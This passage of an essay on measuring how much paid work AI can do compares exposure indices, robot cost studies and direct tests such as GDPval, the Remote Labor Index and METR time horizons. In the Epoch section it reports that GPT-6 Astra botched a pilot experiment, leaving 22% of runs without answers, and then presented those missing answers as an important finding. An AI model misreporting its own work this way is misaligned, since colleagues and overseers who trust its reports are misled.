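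Most of the exposure therefore depended on software that, in many cases, nobody had written yet. In the four-task firm, drafting might be directly exposed, while bookkeeping might be exposed only with added software, because the model needs access to the accounts. The firm's exposure is then 25% if we count only drafting and 50% if we also count bookkeeping. Many economists count tasks that need added software as half, which gives 37.5%.

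None of these figures measures the share of work that AI can take over. If AI exactly halves the time for both exposed tasks, the firm saves three hours of drafting and two of bookkeeping, and somebody still has to do the other five hours. Half of the firm's tasks are exposed, but it saves only 12.5% of its 40 hours.

The threshold also makes exposure a poor measure of progress. If AI improves from saving 10% of the time on a task to saving 45%, the task still counts as unexposed. If AI improves from halving the time to doing the whole task alone, the score doesn't change, because the task already counted in full. This is already a practical problem for occupations near the maximum score. According to Anthropic, the compromise score for computer and mathematical jobs is 94%, but its AI model Claude covered only 33% of those tasks in practice.

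Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call the ratings a real methodological contribution but object to how others use them. The scores describe the AI of 2023 and a list of American occupations, yet they appear in policy reports about other years and countries, often without the caveats that Eloundou and colleagues attached. This is a fair criticism of those reports. It also means that when a 2026 report quotes "47–56% of tasks", the figure doesn't show what has happened since GPT-4.

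### The same rubric with different raters

Rating the tasks again with newer models gives results that vary by model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%. Index.vn's *Why ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude differ on which jobs are most exposed* identifies the models as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, reports that the share of "high exposure" occupations ranged from 14% to 51% across four models.

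The choice of model also affected what the ratings seemed to show about the labour market. Yin and colleagues compared how outcomes changed over time for more exposed and less exposed workers and places. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect, so it does not show that AI creates jobs. Still, depending on which model they used, an economist might have reported that AI was harming local labour markets or found no significant effect.

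Yin and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes can bias estimated effects in either direction, whereas purely random mistakes would mostly pull them towards zero. Such bias could arise if, for example, one model gave office work especially high scores and office towns differed from factory towns in other ways too.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes a more basic objection from the same team, who call the approach circular because it uses the technology under study as the measuring instrument. This is a serious problem for measuring progress. If a 2026 model rates more tasks as exposed than GPT-4 did, AI may have improved, or the new model may just rate the same abilities more highly. Keeping GPT-4 as the rater would hold the standard fixed, but GPT-4 has no information about what later systems can do. Human raters have a similar problem, since their idea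 of what AI can do also changes from year to year.

Yin, in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, still thinks exposure measures are useful for showing where AI's abilities are advancing fastest, if researchers publish a range instead of a single number. That seems right for comparing occupations, but the measures are less useful for tracking progress over time, because researchers could not detect a ten-point rise with a range as wide as 14% to 51%.

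### Indices built in other ways

Indices disagree partly because they measure different things. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built theirs from abilities instead of tasks. They took ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities listed in O*NET, and asked people recruited online how closely each use was related to each ability. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities related to many uses of AI. Nobody judged whether AI could do any of the work or save time on it.

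Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and counted how often similar pairs appeared in the descriptions of an occupation's tasks. His index therefore reflects what inventors were trying to patent, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

These methods rank jobs differently. Webb's index gives power plant operators a high score, plausibly because many patents describe systems that monitor and control equipment. A chatbot would save those operators little time, so the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* gives less reason to rate them highly. The firm's negotiator would probably score high on Felten's index, unlike the operators, because she spends her day understanding and producing speech, and several uses of AI are related to those abilities. Across occupations, Webb's scores have almost no correlation with either of the other two.

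Felten's scores and Eloundou's agree better, but partly because both are high for jobs that involve a lot of mental work. Some patterns that economists had linked to AI exposure, such as a divergence in wages that began before ChatGPT, nearly disappear after controlling for how much mental work a job involves. The scores may therefore reflect desk jobs in general, whose pay can change for many reasons.

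The investment firm Apollo (2026) compared five exposure measures and found that they differ more for occupations with higher average exposure. This is partly arithmetic, because if the average is close to zero, every measure must be close to zero too. But it still limits the indices' usefulness, because they all give low scores to jobs like roofing and differ on the jobs people most want to know about.

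### What robots can do, and what they can do cheaply

Ratings of language models leave out most physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers this work with an index for robots, again built on O*NET, with Claude as the rater. Claude rated whether today's robots can perform a task, a stricter standard than halving the time a person takes. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains the calculation in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work, which comes to 34% of all hours.

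The index distinguishes between places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as public roads. Most of the 74% is possible only in limited settings. A robot that can tighten a bolt on an assembly line counts as able to do the task, though it might not be able to tighten one under a customer's sink.

Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, less than a hundredth of the share they can perform. Packing is one of the few jobs where they do well on both capability and cost. In welding, which is more typical, a robot with a camera can make the weld, but somebody also has to move large parts, climb ladders and check the quality. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

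So one team, using the same list of tasks and the same rater, found that robots can do 74%, 34% or 0.3% of the work. The automation of physical work can look nearly finished or hardly begun, depending on the figure chosen. Anthropic also combines language models and robots and finds that about 80% of tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to one or the other. That total is hard to interpret if exposure to a language model means a person works faster, while exposure to a robot means the robot does the task.

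The figures for ability have some use. Over the past 50 years, the more of a job robots could do, the more its wages and employment fell relative to other jobs. Other causes, such as foreign competition, may have affected the same jobs, but the pattern suggests that knowing what robots can do helps predict which jobs they will eventually affect. As a measure of progress, however, the ability share is likely to rise slowly from here. Each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them, and at that rate the share would rise from 74% to only about 79% in ten years.

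Almost all of the growth in the cost-competitive share is still to come. If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, the share will take 40 years to reach 10%, by which time robots would cost less than a third of what they do now. HLMI and FAOL, as the AI Impacts surveys define them, both require machines to be cheaper than people, so on that price trend neither could arrive by 2047 or for decades after. The researchers who gave HLMI an even chance by then must have expected robot prices to fall much faster, or did not have physical tasks such as welding in mind when they read "every task".

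## What direct tests and records of use show

Survey respondents and raters judge AI's abilities without watching it work. A more direct method is to give AI a piece of paid work and have people compare the result with a professional's. In February 2026, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 74% of the tasks in one such test and on 4% of the projects in another.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

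The 74% comes from OpenAI's test, GDPval. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it. The company started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet.

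The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created together. Most of its projects are jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought the briefs, input files and finished work for these jobs from freelancers on the platform Upwork. In one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a client's earbuds and five animations of their features.

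| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Source | Written by experts | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| AI passes if | Experts prefer its work or call a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as being at least as good as the freelancer's |
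| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The main score for the Remote Labor Index is the automation rate, the share of projects on which AI passes. It gives every project equal weight, although half of them cost $200 or less and some cost over $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report the dollar value of the projects AI completes, and how much less clients would pay for the whole set if they used AI wherever it succeeds at a lower price. Suppose three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $900, and AI can do the first two for $20 each. The automation rate is 67%, but AI has completed only 25% of the work by value, and the client's total bill falls by about 22%.

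Neither test samples the whole economy. GDPval leaves out physical work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes tutoring because it requires talking to clients, search engine optimisation because the results take too long to appear, and back-end programming because graders can't easily inspect it in a web browser. GDPval could include the four-task firm's drafting, but neither test could include its negotiating.

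### Why the scores were so far apart

Brand and Burnham suggest that the gap exists because the freelance projects take people longer and because AI was generally worse at images and sound than at text. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, data retrieval and report writing. The last two are close to what GDPval covers. The most common failure was amateurish work, such as childlike drawings, followed by incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early.

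The working conditions might also have held AI back, but they can't explain most of the gap. In the first round, AI had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The testers later extended the time limit and installed more software, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored about 4% under those conditions.

The two results are therefore compatible, since most of the difference between them comes from which work each test includes. With the February scores, a list of paid work made up of 90% GDPval tasks and 10% freelance projects would have given a task share of 67%, while reversing the proportions would have given 11%.

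### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder and others had first reported 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

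In November 2026 the rate rose again, to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes this figure from Anthropic's published comparisons, which also gave about 21% each for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate has thus doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more, to about 83%.

The rise up to July came partly from changes in the test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave newer models up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what AI can do, but they make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models alone.

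They also cost money. The budget was $30 per project at launch, and by July it was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. If a client spent the full $150 on every project and couldn't tell in advance which attempts would succeed, each success would cost about $950 at a 15.8% automation rate. The average project had cost $633 when a freelancer did it. At 41.3%, the same budget would mean about $360 per success, so a higher automation rate can make AI cheaper than a freelancer even if the price of each attempt stays the same. (Both figures leave out the cost of checking the work.)

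The sample is also small. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 38 successes in 240 projects. If we treat those projects as a random sample of similar work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 21%. That range is narrow enough to show a large improvement since 2025, but too wide to rank two models with similar scores.

GDPval has no equally clear recent trend. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, but its AI judge compares models with one another rather than with human work, so the results cannot show whether the 74% has risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA despite Fable's large gain on the Remote Labor Index, so even which model is best at paid work depends on the list of tasks.

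### Who grades the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its graders with an AI judge. The judge opened the AI's work and the freelancer's in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier models, in line with the 3.3% that human graders had passed. They then applied it to two newer models:

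| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center's explanation is that checking a project requires the same skills as doing it, including competent use of professional software. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match the picture. A grader had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to discover this.

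This kind of error is especially bad for measuring progress because newer models produce flawed work that looks more convincing. By the human graders' scores, the success rate rose about 2.5-fold between the earlier models and Opus 4.8. By the AI judge's scores, it rose about sixfold. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for choosing between them.

Human grading has weaknesses too. Scale Labs reports that the human graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether graders agree on borderline work, which will matter more as more projects come close to passing.

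### Measuring length instead of share

Another way to track progress is to ask how long a task AI can complete. The research organisation METR calls its measure the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an AI model on the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is 50%. If b = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

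METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. METR's first estimates, in March 2025, gave the best model at the time a horizon of about an hour, which later models have far exceeded. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This measure has an advantage over a task share because it isn't capped at 100%. But a 50% success rate is too low for most employers. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a model with an eight-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. That figure depends heavily on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

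If length determined difficulty for all paid work, we could convert a model's time horizon into the share of tasks it can perform. The times humans took to complete projects in the Remote Labor Index follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 11.5 hours. A model with a horizon of 11.5 hours would complete about half of the projects, because its failures on the longer ones would balance its successes on the shorter ones.

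The Center for AI Safety found that the curve doesn't fit. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, even where a skilled person could do so quickly. The freelancers reported their own times, and there were so few successes that the test could have missed a gentle decline. But it would probably have detected a decline as steep as the one in the example, where the odds of success fall 16-fold between two hours and 32 hours.

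Time horizons may still be a good measure of progress in software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. But a model with a one-week horizon in software can't necessarily do most week-long tasks, or even most one-hour tasks, in other fields.

### What the tests leave out

In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, AI receives one set of instructions and all the files it needs, then hands in one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people usually clarify what the client wants, get feedback, and work around their employer's policies and other projects. This simplified setup is more realistic for freelancers than for employees. For example, the clerk at the four-task firm has to know which customers always pay late, which isn't recorded in any file she is given.

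A third test, APEX-Agents, adds some of this mess by including duplicates and half-finished work for other clients in its folders. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and law. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, though the tasks take people only about two hours. An AI judge scored the work against a checklist, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 74% or the 4%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The share of this work that AI could do is therefore 65% if we count criteria and zero if we count finished tasks.

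One failure shows why partial success can be of little use. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A colleague who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

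Like any list that is kept up to date, Epoch's can also hide progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### What people use AI for

Epoch handed its chart-making over to AI once AI was good enough. Records of use show where other people have done something similar. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with its model Claude and uses an AI classifier to match them to the O*NET tasks they most resemble. If someone uploads a month of receipts and asks Claude to sort them by category, that conversation might count towards a bookkeeping task.

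Records of use don't depend on guesses about what AI could do, but matching a conversation to a paid task doesn't prove that AI did paid work. Someone who asks AI for help with receipts, for example, may be doing their own taxes or may throw the result away. Anthropic (2026) also says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions are long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself. The company has changed its methods accordingly, so comparisons with its earlier reports need care.

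The Index can show which parts of a job AI is taking on, which matters as much as the share. Anthropic considered how various jobs would change if they lost the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Travel agents' work would therefore become less skilled and property managers' work more skilled, even if AI took over the same percentage of both jobs.

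In March 2026, Claude's observed use covered only 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with an exposure score of 94% for those jobs. Slow adoption by employers is a common explanation for the gap and surely part of it, since a firm has to reorganise work, buy software and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Cost can also keep a capable technology out of use, as Anthropic found with robots.

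Another explanation is that the 94% is an exposure score, which includes tasks that AI can speed up but not do alone. On Epoch's tasks, which included coding and data analysis, a model that meets 65% of the criteria may well save an employee time but be unable to replace her.

The 33% figure covers only Claude users, so the share of these tasks for which people use some AI product is probably higher. But a task can count as covered when only a minority of the people who do it use Claude. Sorting receipts, for example, may count even if just one bookkeeper in twenty uses Claude for it.

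Slow adoption therefore can't account for the whole 61-point gap, and the gap is not a forecast of how much use will grow. A representative survey of workers could help separate the explanations if it asked which tasks they had used any AI product for in the past week, how much of each task the AI did, and whether they had to redo the work.
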